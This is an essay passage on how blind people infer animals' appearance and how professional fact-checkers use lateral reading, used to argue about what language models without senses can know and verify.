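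Blind people's knowledge of animals is less complete. Judy Kim and colleagues found that blind and sighted people agree that elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted participants judged bears to be larger than cows. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* also found the largest differences between blind and sighted people for animals, and *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* found that their similarity judgements agreed least for birds. Few people handle a crow and a dove, so a blind person usually learns about them only from words.

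Blind people's knowledge of what animals look like may come more from inference than from remembered descriptions such as "elephants are grey". In 2019, Kim and her colleagues compared what blind and sighted people believed about animals' appearance. The pattern of disagreements suggests that blind people infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. They might reason, for example, that a bat has the texture of a mammal and the shape of a bird. The researchers also measured how easily sighted people could put each aspect of appearance into words. Colour was the easiest, but blind and sighted people disagreed about it most, which counts against the idea that blind people rely on remembered descriptions.

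Inferences like these are judgements of plausibility, and they are often right. When they are wrong, as with the bear and the cow, the errors are in details that people normally learn by sight. This supports a limited version of the embodied view, in which lacking a sense leaves gaps in knowledge about what people perceive through it, as seemed to happen with text-only models' ratings of words. It doesn't support the idea that someone without the sense loses the general ability to tell true accounts from plausible ones, since blindness gives people no reason to be worse at, for example, working out when a bishop died.

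Blind people are only partly comparable to language models, because they have bodies. They can touch and hear things, and they have moved among objects and people all their lives. Their case shows that people can learn facts about colour without seeing it, but not that a mind with no senses could learn them.

### Claims that nobody can check by looking

A body lets people check some claims on the spot, such as whether a gate is unlocked. But they depend on testimony for most claims about history, science and distant places.

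People differ greatly in how well they judge testimony. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew watched ten historians, ten professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates assess unfamiliar websites. The historians and students often stayed on the page, read it closely, and trusted features that anyone can fake, such as an official-looking logo or a respectable domain name. The fact-checkers glanced at the page, then opened new tabs to look up the organisation behind it in other sources. Wineburg and McGrew call this method lateral reading. The fact-checkers reached better conclusions in much less time.

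The sample was small, and the fact-checkers were doing a version of their daily work. But all 45 participants could see the screen equally well, so their senses can't explain the difference. The people who stayed on the page mostly tested whether it was coherent and looked right. The fact-checkers looked for agreement among sources that had not copied one another, the kind of agreement that makes witnesses credible. That requires access to other documents and some sense of whom to trust, and a model with a search tool has the first of these.
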